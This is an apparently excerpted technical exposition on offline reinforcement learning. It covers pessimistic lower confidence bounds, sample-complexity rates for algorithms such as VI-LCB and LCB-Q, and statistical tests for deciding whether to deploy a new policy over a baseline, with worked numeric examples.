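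The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to V^π_{h+1} rather than to V⁻_{h+1}, which is computed from data. Rashidinejad and colleagues can apply it to the computed value in their finite-horizon algorithm because each step in their model has its own set of states. The records used to compute P̂_h are therefore independent of the later-step records used to compute V⁻_{h+1}. If the analyst pools steps, the same transitions can affect both quantities, and the independence no longer holds. Using V^π_{h+1} avoids this problem when the policy is fixed in advance.

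### A two-step example

Suppose a decision maker chooses between two actions, "old" and "new", and each leads to a good state G or a bad state B. The only reward comes in that state. The log contains 400 trials of old, of which 280 (70%) reached G, and 16 trials of new, of which 13 (81%) reached G. The average reward was 0.9 over the 293 visits to G and 0.2 over the 123 visits to B.

The four estimated quantities are the mean rewards in G and B and the average continuation values after old and new, so M = 4. With δ = 0.05, ln(2M/δ) = ln 160 ≈ 5.08. The recursion begins with the final rewards.

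| State | Visits | Average | Width b | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 293 | 0.9 | 0.093 | 0.807 | 0.993 |
| B | 123 | 0.2 | 0.144 | 0.056 | 0.344 |

At the first step, the general formula would use a range of H = 2. But the first step pays nothing, so the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and a range of 1 is enough. The width is then 0.080 for old and 0.398 for new. The lower bounds are

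old: 0.70 × 0.807 + 0.30 × 0.056 − 0.080 ≈ 0.50,

new: 0.8125 × 0.807 + 0.1875 × 0.056 − 0.398 ≈ 0.27.

The upper bounds use the upper values for G and B and add the width.

| Action | Trials | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 400 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| New | 16 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 1 (clipped from 1.27) |

The optimistic and greedy rules pick new, while the pessimistic rule picks old. This difference comes from the first step, where we have only 16 trials to estimate how often new leads to G. Uncertainty about the final rewards matters little, because it lowers the two bounds by nearly the same amount (0.108 for old and 0.103 for new). If new reached G at the same rate in an experiment whose size was fixed beforehand, about 95 trials would be enough to raise its lower bound above old's.

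Using the known range of the rewards tightens the lower bounds. With a range of 2 at the first step, they would fall to 0.42 for old and 0 for new.

Clipping inside the recursion can also tighten the bound. If B had only 20 visits with the same average, its unclipped lower bound would be −0.16. Raising this to 0 before using it at the first step would increase the lower bound for old by about 0.05.

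### When averaging whole episodes is better

For these two actions, the recursion gives looser bounds than a much simpler method, which ignores G and B, treats old and new as arms of a bandit, and averages the final rewards after each. If those averages were also 0.69 and 0.77, the bandit method's lower bounds would be 0.62 and 0.40, while the recursion's are 0.50 and 0.27. The recursion's bounds are looser because it subtracts a penalty at each step instead of one for the whole episode.

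The recursion is useful when few logged episodes follow the policy from start to finish, as in the earlier dosing problem. With 10 blood-pressure states, three randomly chosen doses and 10 steps, any one policy matches every dose in only about 1.7 of 100,000 episodes on average. But if the patients are evenly spread over the states, each state-action pair has about 3,300 records at each step. With δ = 0.05, the recursion's penalties for a fixed policy then add up to about 1.9, compared with a maximum total reward of 10.

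An intermediate method shares records between policies without subtracting a penalty at each step. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) bounds a policy's value directly in MDPs where only one path leads to each state. For each final state the policy can reach, the method pools the episodes of every policy consistent with reaching that state. The width for the whole policy depends on the final state with the fewest pooled episodes, so the bound works well when every final state has many but can be loose if even one has few. The recursion instead weights each penalty by how often the policy reaches the state-action pair in the empirical model.

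### How penalties add up along the path

If no bound needs clipping, expanding the recursion gives

V⁻_1(s) = (estimated value of π from s) − E[ b_1 + b_2 + … + b_H ],

where the expectation follows π through the empirical model. In other words, the lower bound is the value π would have in the empirical model if every average reward were reduced by its penalty. For old in the example, the total penalty is 0.080 + 0.108 = 0.188. Clipping can only make the reduction smaller.

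The sum arises because an error at one step passes into the estimates for all earlier steps. A lemma in *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly splits the error in the predicted value into a sum of one-step prediction errors along the policy's path, for any model of the MDP and any policy. Dann and colleagues bound the width of the whole confidence interval in the same way. The width at each step is at most 2b plus the average width at the next step, so V⁺_1 − V⁻_1 is at most twice the expected total penalty.

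Penalties, like errors in the empirical model, matter little at pairs the policy rarely visits. A long horizon is a bigger problem, because there are more penalties and the early ones are larger. If every pair the policy uses has n records at every step, the total is

(H(H+1)/2) √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

The table shows the result for a deterministic policy with 10 states, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Horizon | Penalty at step 1 | Total penalty | Share of the maximum total reward |
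|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 3.5 | 35% |
| 20 | 1.3 | 14 | 70% |
| 30 | 2.1 | 32 | over 100% |

Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the total penalty but only doubles the maximum reward. To keep the penalty at the same share of the maximum, the analyst needs about four times as many records of each pair at each step. With 30 steps and 1,000 records, the lower bound is 0 even if every reward in the log was 1.

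In that case the analyst can get a tighter bound by ignoring the later rewards. Rewards are never negative, so a lower bound on the total over the first 14 steps is also a lower bound on the total over all 30. If every recorded reward was 1, the 14-step recursion gives about 7.1 instead of 0. The analyst must choose where to stop before seeing the data, or divide δ among the possible stopping points.

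Much of the bound's looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the remaining reward to vary over its full range at every step. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls the resulting penalty "overly pessimistic" compared with one based on the variance of the next state's value, which is often much smaller.

### Discounted rewards

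With a discount factor γ there is no last step from which to work backwards. Moulin and Neu (2023), in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*, point out that the algorithm must instead solve a fixed-point equation, in which the same unknown values appear on both sides. For the lower bound, the equations are

Q⁻(s,a) = max{ 0, r̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s'|s,a) V⁻(s') − b(s,a) },

V⁻(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q⁻(s,a).

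The derivation of b is the same, with Y_i = r_i + γV^π(s'_i). Its largest possible value is 1 + γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ), so

b(s,a) = (1/(1−γ)) √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

Here M counts only the state-action pairs that π uses, because V^π is the same at every step. If the log consists of whole trajectories, the width must again be valid for every n.

The analyst can solve the equations by starting with V⁻ = 0 everywhere and repeatedly putting the current values into the right-hand side. This converges because each update brings any two different guesses for V⁻ closer together. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their updates contain the same r̂ and the same b, which cancel when we subtract one result from the other. This leaves γ times an average of the differences between the guesses, which is at most γd. Clipping both results at 0 and averaging over actions can't increase this difference.

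Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ, so there is exactly one solution and the iteration converges to it from any starting point. Starting from 0, the error after t rounds is at most γ^t/(1−γ), the same error bound that Chi and colleagues give for their pessimistic algorithm. Getting within 0.01 of the solution takes at most 66 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 917 for γ = 0.99.

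If the iteration starts from 0, it can stop early and still give a valid lower bound on the good event. This is because 0 is at most V^π and, by the induction argument, updating a lower bound gives another lower bound. The values rise each round, so more rounds only tighten the bound. The optimistic version should start from 1/(1−γ), so that every round gives a valid upper bound and the values fall towards the solution.

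Penalties accumulate here too. If every state-action pair has n records, the total penalty is b/(1−γ), which is proportional to the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). With 10 states, 1,000 records of each pair and δ = 0.05, the total penalty is 5.5 when γ = 0.9, and the maximum value is 10. When γ = 0.95, the penalty is about 22, which exceeds the maximum value of 20, so the lower bound is 0.

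The convergence argument also relies on the tabular model, where P̂ consists of frequencies that add up to 1. Moulin and Neu explain that the least-squares estimates used for larger problems with linear function approximation don't necessarily shrink distances this way. Their optimistic method avoids the contraction argument by limiting how much the policy changes in each round.

Some penalties depend on the value estimate. Dann and colleagues and *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) use penalties that include the variance of the next step's estimated value and 1/H times the expected gap between that value's upper and lower bounds. This causes no difficulty with a finite horizon, because the next step's bounds are already final when the algorithm reaches step h. In the discounted case, two guesses for V⁻ would have different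 penalties, which no longer cancel. Raising V⁻ could also increase the penalty more than the estimate. Chi and colleagues show that iteration still converges for one carefully chosen variance-based penalty.

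## How much logged data does planning with lower bounds need?

Planning with lower bounds needs enough records of the states and actions that one good policy visits, but it doesn't need records of the others. In a discounted tabular MDP with S states, the best proven sample size is proportional to S, to the coverage coefficient C* and to the cube of the effective horizon. Halving the permitted sub-optimality ε quadruples it. These formulas show how the requirement grows, but the constants in the proofs are too large for calculating how many records to collect.

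### The coverage inequality

The planner uses the version of the backward recursion that takes the action with the highest Q⁻ in each state. Rashidinejad and colleagues call this method VI-LCB, for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. Let π̂ be the policy it produces.

V⁻ now depends on the same records as P̂, so the good event has to concern V⁻ itself. For every step, state and action, it requires

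| r̂_h(s,a) + Σ P̂_h(s'|s,a) V⁻_{h+1}(s') − r_h(s,a) − Σ P_h(s'|s,a) V⁻_{h+1}(s') | ≤ b_h(s,a).

An analyst can ensure this by widening the penalty, using separate records for each step, or making a leave-one-out argument, comparing V⁻ with a version computed without the records from one state.

On the good event, the same induction as for a fixed policy shows that V⁻ is at most the value of π̂. For the other direction, take any policy π. The planner picks the best action, so V⁻_h(s) is at least the average of Q⁻_h(s,a) over π's actions. Each Q⁻_h(s,a) is in turn at least r_h(s,a) + Σ P_h(s'|s,a) V⁻_{h+1}(s') − 2b_h(s,a). The gap between V^π and V⁻ at one step is therefore at most 2b plus the average gap at the states π reaches next. Adding up the steps gives

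V^π̂ ≥ V⁻ ≥ V^π − 2 E_π[ b_1 + b_2 + … + b_H ],

where the expectation follows π through the real MDP. With one state and one step, this is the bandit limit of 2b(a*) on the loss.

In the earlier two-step example, the penalties along the path added up to 0.188 for the old action and 0.50 for the new one. The pessimistic choice can be worse than either action by at most twice that action's penalty, so it is at most 0.38 worse than the old action. For the new action the bound is 1.0, which is the whole range of the reward, so it is uninformative.

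State-action pairs that π never visits have no weight in the expectation, however large their penalties. In the dosing problem with 10 states and 3 doses, a deterministic policy uses only 10 of the 30 pairs at each step, and the log could lack the other 20. Without penalties, errors at those other pairs can change the plan. If the average at a rarely tried pair is too high by chance, it raises the estimates for every state that can lead there, so the plan may steer patients towards that pair from several steps away.

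### When the log doesn't cover a good policy

As in a bandit, the most useful guarantee may come from a policy other than the best one. Suppose the best policy over 10 steps has a value of 9 but an expected total penalty of 5. Its guarantee is 9 − 2 × 5 = −1, which is useless. If a policy already in use has a value of 7 and a penalty of 0.4, π̂ is guaranteed a value of at least 7 − 2 × 0.4 = 6.2.

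If the log covers only bad policies, the guarantee may be no better than their values. No other method can guarantee more in general, because a log that never contains the best policy's action would be the same whether that action led to excellent or terrible outcomes.

Missing records for a pair do little harm if the best policy rarely reaches it. Suppose the best policy has a 1% chance of reaching a pair with no records. Q⁻ is never negative, so the gap at that pair is at most the reward still available, and the missing records add at most 0.1 to the loss over 10 steps. C* is infinite in this case, so a guarantee written in terms of C* would be useless, but the inequality still gives a useful bound.

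Coverage is harder to state when the process runs forever and the aim is the highest average reward per step. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, prove a guarantee that depends only on properties of the target policy. Earlier guarantees also involved quantities such as the slowest mixing time of any policy, which measures how long the starting state keeps affecting the process. But Zurek and colleagues use hard examples to show that, under their conditions, records of the states the target policy visits in the long run are not enough.

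### From penalties to a sample size

In the discounted case, the inequality becomes

loss ≤ (2/(1−γ)) Σ d^π*(s,a) b(s,a).

The optimal policy uses one action per state, so the sum has at most S terms. A log of N records contains about N·μ(s,a) of each pair, which is at least N·d^π*(s,a)/C*. Putting this number into Hoeffding's penalty leaves the square root of d^π* in each term, and the square roots of S shares that add up to 1 can total at most √S. Writing L for the logarithm in the penalty, we get

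loss ≤ (2/(1−γ)²) √( S C* L / (2N) ).

Setting the right-hand side to ε gives a sample size of order SC*/((1−γ)⁴ε²). The number of actions appears explicitly only in the logarithm, but it can also affect C*. If the logged data has the right distribution of states but contains each of the A actions equally often in every state, C* equals A.

Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a rate of SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²). One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because their version of VI-LCB divides the log among roughly 1/(1−γ) rounds, so each round uses fewer records. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reuse the whole log in every round and justify this with a leave-one-out argument. They remove another factor by changing the penalty.

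### Using the variance of the next state's value

Hoeffding's penalty allows for the remaining reward to vary over its full range at every step, which can't happen. Suppose the horizon is H and the rewards are known. A policy's total reward in one run is its expected total plus, for each step, the difference between the value of the state reached and the value expected before the transition. These differences are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of the total. The total lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4.

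For 10 steps, the variances add up to at most 25, while the ranges used in Hoeffding's inequality allow a total of 71. For 100 steps, the figures are 2,500 and about 82,000. With discounting, a similar calculation shows that the variance of the next state's value, averaged over the policy's visits, is of order 1/(1−γ), while Hoeffding's inequality allows for order 1/(1−γ)².

Li and colleagues exploit this with a Bernstein-style penalty. Let ℓ = ln(N/((1−γ)δ)), and let Var(V⁻) be the variance of V⁻(s') under the estimated transition probabilities P̂(·|s,a). Then

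b(s,a) = min{ max{ √( c_b ℓ Var(V⁻) / N(s,a) ), 2c_b ℓ / ((1−γ)N(s,a)) }, 1/(1−γ) } + 5/N,

where c_b is a constant. The first term shrinks when the possible next states have similar values, and the second allows for error in the estimated variance. The resulting sample size is of order

SC*/((1−γ)³ε²).

Suppose S = 10, C* = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, which is 2% of the maximum value. Without constants and logarithms, the formula with five factors of 1/(1−γ) gives 100 million records, and the one with three gives 1 million. Reusing records and using the variance each reduce the requirement by a factor of 10. If the analyst sets ε to a fixed share of the maximum value, the requirement grows with the cube of the effective horizon under the first formula and linearly under the second.

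A log can be large enough for planning but too small to estimate the transition model well. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the model has 10 million transition probabilities. For C* = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives 2 million records, again ignoring constants. Planning needs only the average of V⁻ over the next states, which can be accurate even if the individual probabilities are not.

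Li and colleagues also give a fixed-horizon version of the guarantee that uses the actual variances along the optimal policy's path. If the optimal policy's transitions are deterministic, those variances are 0 and the main term vanishes. The rest of the bound falls like K^(−3/4) for K logged episodes, faster than the usual K^(−1/2).

### How close this is to the best possible

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower limit on the data needed. If the log is smaller than a constant times SC*/((1−γ)³ε²), they construct two MDPs such that any method misses the target ε with probability at least 1/8 in one of them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, treats this result as settling the tabular question, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) cites the rate as optimal.

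Strictly, both limits use a clipped coefficient, the largest value of

min{ d^π*(s,a), 1/S } / μ(s,a).

With clipping, the log can contain the optimal policy's most visited state-action pairs much less often than the policy visits them. Suppose the policy spends 91% of its time in one of 10 states and 1% in each of the others. A log with 10% of its records on the policy's most visited pair and 1% on each of its other nine pairs has C* = 9.1 but a clipped coefficient of 1. The clipped coefficient can fall to about 1/S, which removes the factor of S from the required sample size. Li and colleagues caution that this requires the optimal policy to concentrate on a few states, and that real data often don't fit this description.

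The match also does not cover logs that come almost entirely from an expert policy. When C* is below 1 + 1/N, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of order S/((1−γ)⁴N), which falls like 1/N instead of 1/√N. They conjecture that VI-LCB adapts optimally for every C*, as the LCB rule does in contextual bandits.

The result of Li and colleagues also has no burn-in (a minimum log size that a method needs before its optimal rate applies). PEVI-Adv, an earlier model-based algorithm for a fixed horizon, reaches the optimal rate only once the log exceeds H⁹SC* records, which is 40 billion when H = 10 and SC* = 40. Without a burn-in, the formula holds for every ε up to the maximum value, but a tiny log still isn't useful, because any policy meets the target when ε is at that maximum.

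C* is normally unknown, so an analyst can't use these formulas to decide in advance whether a log is large enough. But after running VI-LCB, the analyst can use the computed V⁻ as a lower confidence bound on the value of the returned policy.

### Fixed horizons

With a horizon of H steps, the optimal rate is H⁴SC*/ε² recorded transitions, or H³SC*/ε² episodes. The power of H in the transition count is one higher than the power of 1/(1−γ) in the discounted case because the transition probabilities may differ at each step, so there are H times as many to learn.

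Transitions within an episode depend on one another, which complicates the proof. Li and colleagues split the log in half and use one half to compute, for each state and step, a number of visits that the other half almost certainly reaches. They then keep that many randomly chosen transitions from the other half. The kept transitions behave almost like independent draws. Earlier versions of VI-LCB split the log into H parts, which multiplied the data required by H. Hoeffding's penalty multiplied it by H again, bringing the total to H⁶SC*/ε².

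### Pessimistic Q-learning

Q-learning avoids building a transition model by updating a table of Q-values after each record. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to this update. In their algorithm LCB-Q, the nth record of a pair at step h, with reward r and next state s', changes the table to

Q_h(s,a) ← (1−η_n) Q_h(s,a) + η_n ( r + V_{h+1}(s') − b_n ),

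with η_n = (H+1)/(H+n) and b_n = c_b √( H³ ln²(SAT/δ) / n ), where T is the number of transitions in the log. V_h(s) is the highest value that any action in s has reached so far. Keeping an earlier, higher value is safe because on the good event it was already a valid lower bound.

The learning rate η_n gives recent records more weight because early updates relied on poor estimates of later values. The table effectively averages only about n/H records, so the penalty contains H³ instead of the H² in the Hoeffding penalty. The algorithm reads the log once and stores about SAH values, whereas a full transition model has S²AH entries.

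LCB-Q needs H⁶SC*/ε² transitions, the same as VI-LCB with Hoeffding's penalty and H-fold splitting. A second algorithm, LCB-Q-Advantage, reduces the noise by holding a reference estimate V̄ of the values fixed for periods that double in length, updating it after each one. It estimates the average of V̄ from many records and uses recent records only for the small difference V − V̄. The table shows the rates for H = 10 and SC* = 40, without constants and logarithms.

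| Method | Transitions needed | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB, Hoeffding, H-fold splitting | H⁶SC*/ε² | 40 million | 4 billion |
| LCB-Q | H⁶SC*/ε² | 40 million | 4 billion |
| PEVI-Adv | H⁴SC*/ε² + H^6.5 SC*/ε | 127 million | 1.3 billion |
| LCB-Q-Advantage | H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁵SC*/ε | 4.4 million | 80 million |
| VI-LCB, Bernstein | H⁴SC*/ε² | 0.4 million | 40 million |

LCB-Q-Advantage matches the optimal rate when ε is at most 1/H. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, no one yet knows whether any model-free method can be optimal for every ε while keeping its memory advantage.

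### Other objectives

Some recent results have faster rates because they change the goal. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) reduces the reward at each step by 1/η times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. Its pessimistic Q-learning algorithm then needs a number of samples proportional to ηH⁷/ε, so halving ε only doubles that number. Without pessimism, the paper's bound has the same dependence on ε but contains a factor of e^(ηH(H+1)), which is about 6×10⁴⁷ for η = 1 and H = 10.

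This doesn't beat the lower limit for ordinary rewards. With a uniform reference policy, the penalty for departing from it can reduce reward by up to H ln(A)/η. Coming within ε of the best ordinary value therefore requires η to grow like H ln(A)/ε, and the rate returns to 1/ε².

New proofs are needed for other goals, such as the recursive entropic risk measures studied in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*. These measures don't average rewards in the ordinary way, so analyses that add up expected errors along a path don't carry over directly.

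### Proven and tuned constants

The proof by Li and colleagues uses c_b = 144 in the discounted case. With γ = 0.9, N = 1 million and δ = 0.05, the second term of the penalty is about 55,000/N(s,a). The penalty therefore stays at its maximum of 10, the largest possible value of any policy, until a pair has about 5,500 visits. Even if every reward equals 1, V⁻ remains 0 until the penalty drops below 1, which takes about 55,000 visits per pair. In a log of a million records, at most 18 pairs can have that many visits.

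By comparison, with 10 states, Hoeffding's penalty for one policy fixed in advance drops below 1 after 300 visits. That penalty doesn't cover a policy learned from the same log, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it shows that a bound with a better rate can have a much larger penalty at realistic log sizes.

The constants in the sample sizes are just as loose. For S = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.2 and a clipped coefficient of 4, the formula gave 1 million records. The proven upper limit is this figure multiplied by 21,000 × 144 and a logarithm, or about 120 trillion records. The lower limit is the same figure divided by 25,088, so it rules out success only with fewer than about 40 records. The two limits have matching rates, but the number of records needed could be anywhere between them. Li and colleagues describe their constants as conservative. For LCB-Q, the theorem requires c_b to be "sufficiently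 large" but doesn't give a number.

Li and colleagues tested the fixed-horizon version of VI-LCB on the gambler's problem with c_b = 0.05, although their proof uses c_b = 16. In this problem, a player with up to 50 dollars bets on at most 100 coin flips, each with a 45% chance of heads, and wins on reaching 50. With 50 samples and 10 repetitions, VI-LCB had a smaller average loss at every starting balance than value iteration without a penalty. It also did better at every log size from 54 to 22,026, especially the small ones. On a logarithmic scale, its loss fell with a slope of −0.502, close to the −0.5 that the theory predicts.

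These experiments support the claims that the penalty helps in small samples and that the loss depends on N as predicted. They don't test the main advantage of pessimism, because the researchers drew samples for every state, action and step. They also don't test how the loss depends on H, S or C*.

The second term of the fixed-horizon penalty is c_b H ln(NH/δ)/n for a pair with n records. With the proven constant, c_b = 16, this term would have exceeded 1 for any δ, even at n = 22,026. Since a game pays at most 1, every lower bound would have been 0, and the algorithm would have had no basis for choosing a bet.

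With a tuned constant, the algorithm may still choose well, but V⁻ no longer has a known probability of being a correct lower bound, and the coverage inequality also loses its guarantee. A modest reduction in the penalty is enough to cause this. If a Hoeffding penalty limits the probability of each error to 0.25%, cutting the penalty to a third of its size raises that limit to 51%.

Tuning also requires a way to judge the results. Researchers can compute the optimal value in the gambler's problem, but a hospital with only a log can't do this for its own problem. It can instead use part of the log to choose a policy, with any constant, and compute a lower bound for that policy from independent episodes in the rest. Because the policy is fixed before the analyst uses those episodes, the narrower penalty for a fixed policy applies. If the hospital tests several constants this way, it has to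 divide δ among the resulting policies.

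## When does a lower bound justify deploying a new policy?

A lower bound justifies deploying a new policy if the bound is at least the value the decision maker requires and expected reward captures the outcomes that matter. The required value is usually the value of the policy already in use, called the baseline policy.

### The deployment rule and its price

The analyst computes a lower confidence bound L on the candidate policy's value, replaces the baseline with the candidate if L is at least the required level ρ, and otherwise keeps the baseline. When the bound holds, the candidate's value is at least L, so the rule never deploys a candidate whose value is below ρ. *InvEvolve* (2026) applies this rule to inventory policies written by a language model and keeps the reference policy when no candidate's lower bound reaches the threshold.

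The level ρ can differ from the baseline's value. A hospital might set ρ 0.02 higher to cover the cost of retraining staff, or 0.01 lower if the new treatment is cheaper.

The rule can reject a good policy because there are too few records. If the candidate's mean reward exceeds ρ by Δ, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² records are enough for it to pass with probability at least 1−δ. For δ = 0.05, this is about 600 records if Δ = 0.1 and 60,000 if Δ = 0.01. With the same δ, 20 patients and ρ = 0.70, a new treatment passes only if all 20 recover. A treatment with a true recovery rate of 95% would fail 64% of the time, so a rejection is weak evidence against the candidate.

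### Three tests against a baseline

Suppose the baseline averages a reward of 0.60 over 1,000 records and the candidate averages 0.66 over 2,000 separate records. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. The result depends on how the analyst treats the uncertainty in the baseline's value.

| Test | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline value known to be 0.60 | 0.66 − 0.027 = 0.633 against 0.60 | Deploy |
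| Candidate's lower bound against baseline's upper bound | 0.630 against 0.643 | Keep the baseline |
| Lower bound on the difference | 0.06 − 0.047 = 0.013 against 0 | Deploy |

The first test suits a baseline with many records, because after a million records the baseline's own width is only 0.001. With 1,000 records, treating the baseline's average as exact is a mistake. If both policies had a true mean of 0.60 and rewards were 0 or 1, the analyst would deploy the candidate about 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% if the baseline's mean were known to be 0.60.

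In the second test, either bound could be wrong, so each gets a failure probability of δ/2. The third test applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two averages. A single record can change that difference by at most 1/n_b if it comes from the baseline's n_b records, or 1/n_c if it comes from the candidate's n_c. The width is then

√( (ln(1/δ)/2) · (1/n_b + 1/n_c) ).

The direct test is tighter because the second test allows for the baseline's average being too low and the candidate's too high, each by its full width, which is unlikely in independent samples. At the full δ, the separate widths are 0.039 and 0.027, which add up to 0.066, while the width for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.047. If the averages stayed the same, the second test would need about 2.4 times as many records as the direct test. The data can therefore be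 conclusive even when the intervals overlap.

Bounding the difference between two policies' values directly, instead of bounding each value separately, can have a larger advantage when one log supplies both estimates. In a log gathered by the baseline, a record with reward r and importance weight w contributes wr to the candidate's estimate and r to the baseline's, so it contributes wr − r to the difference. Where the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, w = 1 and the contribution is 0. Suppose the baseline picks one of two treatments at random, the candidate differs only in always giving the first treatment to a particular 10% of patients, and 60% of patients recover on either treatment. With 10,000 records, the empirical Bernstein width for the difference is about 0.008, while separate widths for the two policies add up to 0.034. *Learning from User Interactions with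 Rankings* (2020) bounds the difference directly when choosing a ranking policy for each search query. An earlier method, SEA, compared the new policy's lower bound with the trusted policy's upper bound.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues warn that an analyst who repeats an inconclusive test on more data needs a bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructs a confidence sequence for the candidate policy's value minus the current policy's. The analyst can deploy the candidate once the lower end rises above 0 and discard it once the upper end falls below 0.

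### Selecting and testing on separate records

The tests above assume that the analyst chose the candidate without looking at the test records. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) ensure this by splitting the log. Their algorithm chooses a single candidate using a training set of one fifth of the episodes, then tests it once on the other four fifths. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

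During the search, the algorithm uses the training set to predict each policy's lower bound on a data set the size of the test set. Among policies predicted to pass the test, it picks the one with the highest estimated value. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound.

With few episodes, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training set but then fail. To limit this, the algorithm can consider only mixtures that follow a new policy with probability α and the initial policy otherwise, and choose α by cross-validation. With α = 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70% under the mixture.

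To estimate the candidate's value, Thomas and colleagues scale each episode's total reward to lie between 0 and 1. They then multiply it by the episode's importance weight, which is the product of the weights at each step. They compare three lower bounds on the mean of these weighted totals:

- The concentration bound, from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), replaces totals above a cap c with c and applies the empirical Bernstein inequality.
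- Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed, which is only approximately true.
- The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the episodes 2,000 times.

Only the concentration bound has a guarantee for finite samples. It never failed in simulations on data with a heavy upper tail, which ran 100,000 trials at each sample size. The bootstrap failed about 5% of the time, as intended, and the t-test's failure rate rose toward 5% as the sample grew.

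Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a small gridworld, on Mountain Car (a standard control problem) and on a simulation of targeted advertising built from a company's data. On Mountain Car, the concentration bound never led to a new policy with 50 episodes, but it did with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation chose α. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. An incremental version of the algorithm repeatedly deploys a policy and collects more data. Using the bootstrap, this version improved the policy with as few as 50 episodes.

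The incremental version wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in the other two problems, although δ was 5%. But the advertising result comes from only ten trials. If each trial had a 5% chance of an error, all ten would be free of errors about 60% of the time. The researchers also set ρ to an estimate of the initial policy's value, so the test didn't account for uncertainty in the baseline.

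Repeated deployment needs its own correction. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) put the chance of deploying at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), which follows the 2015 method, gives round k a failure probability of δ/2^k, so the total stays below δ for any number of rounds. By round 10, this makes the Hoeffding width 82% larger than for a single test at δ = 0.05.

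### Testing many candidates on the whole log

The analyst can test every candidate on the whole log and divide δ between them, instead of splitting the log. With 100 candidates, this widens Hoeffding's margin by 59%, while setting aside a fifth of the records to choose one candidate widens it by 12%. This split gives the narrower margin with three or more candidates, but a fifth of the log may be too little to find the best one.

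*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses simultaneous lower bounds to choose N, the number of responses a language model generates before a scoring rule picks one. The method selects the N with the highest lower bound on improvement over N = 1, and keeps N = 1 if no bound is positive. Its guarantee against doing worse than N = 1 relies on large samples.

Both approaches do poorly when effects are small compared with the noise and there are many candidates, according to Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*. Their method uses the whole log for both selection and testing, but makes the selection insensitive to any single record, as in differential privacy. This limits how far the choice can adapt to chance patterns, so a smaller correction to the bounds is enough. On data from a company that wanted to personalise its text messages, the largest improvements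 they report are a 300% higher rate of detecting acceptable policies and 150% larger gains.

A pessimistic planner's V⁻, or a policy certificate like those Dann and colleagues compute, also holds for a policy learned from the same data, though often with a much wider margin.

### Importance weights or a model

Importance weighting doesn't need a model of the MDP. Thomas and colleagues note that their method also works when the decision maker sees only part of the state, as long as the policies depend only on what the log records. A model-based bound would be wrong if the recorded state left out something that affects the next transition. If the log lacks an action that the candidate policy takes, the importance-weighted estimate is too low on average, so a lower bound based on it is still valid.

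The weakness of importance weighting is that weights multiply along an episode. In *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018), one bound for total rewards between 0 and 1 has the width

2 √( d₂ (4−3δ) / (δN) ),

where N is the number of episodes and d₂ is the average squared weight under the logging policy. Suppose the logging policy picks between two actions at random and the candidate picks the first about 66% of the time. Then d₂ is about 1.1 for one step, 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 for 10 steps and 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 for 50. With δ = 0.05, a width of 0.1 takes about 80,000 episodes for 10 steps and 3.6 million for 50. These figures are high partly because the formula contains 1/δ and not its logarithm, but the exponential growth comes from the weights.

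The penalties in a model-based bound also grow with the horizon, but only polynomially. Importance weighting is therefore better for short episodes or for candidate policies close to the logging policy, while a model is better for long episodes in which the recorded state is complete.

### Falling back on the baseline where records are few

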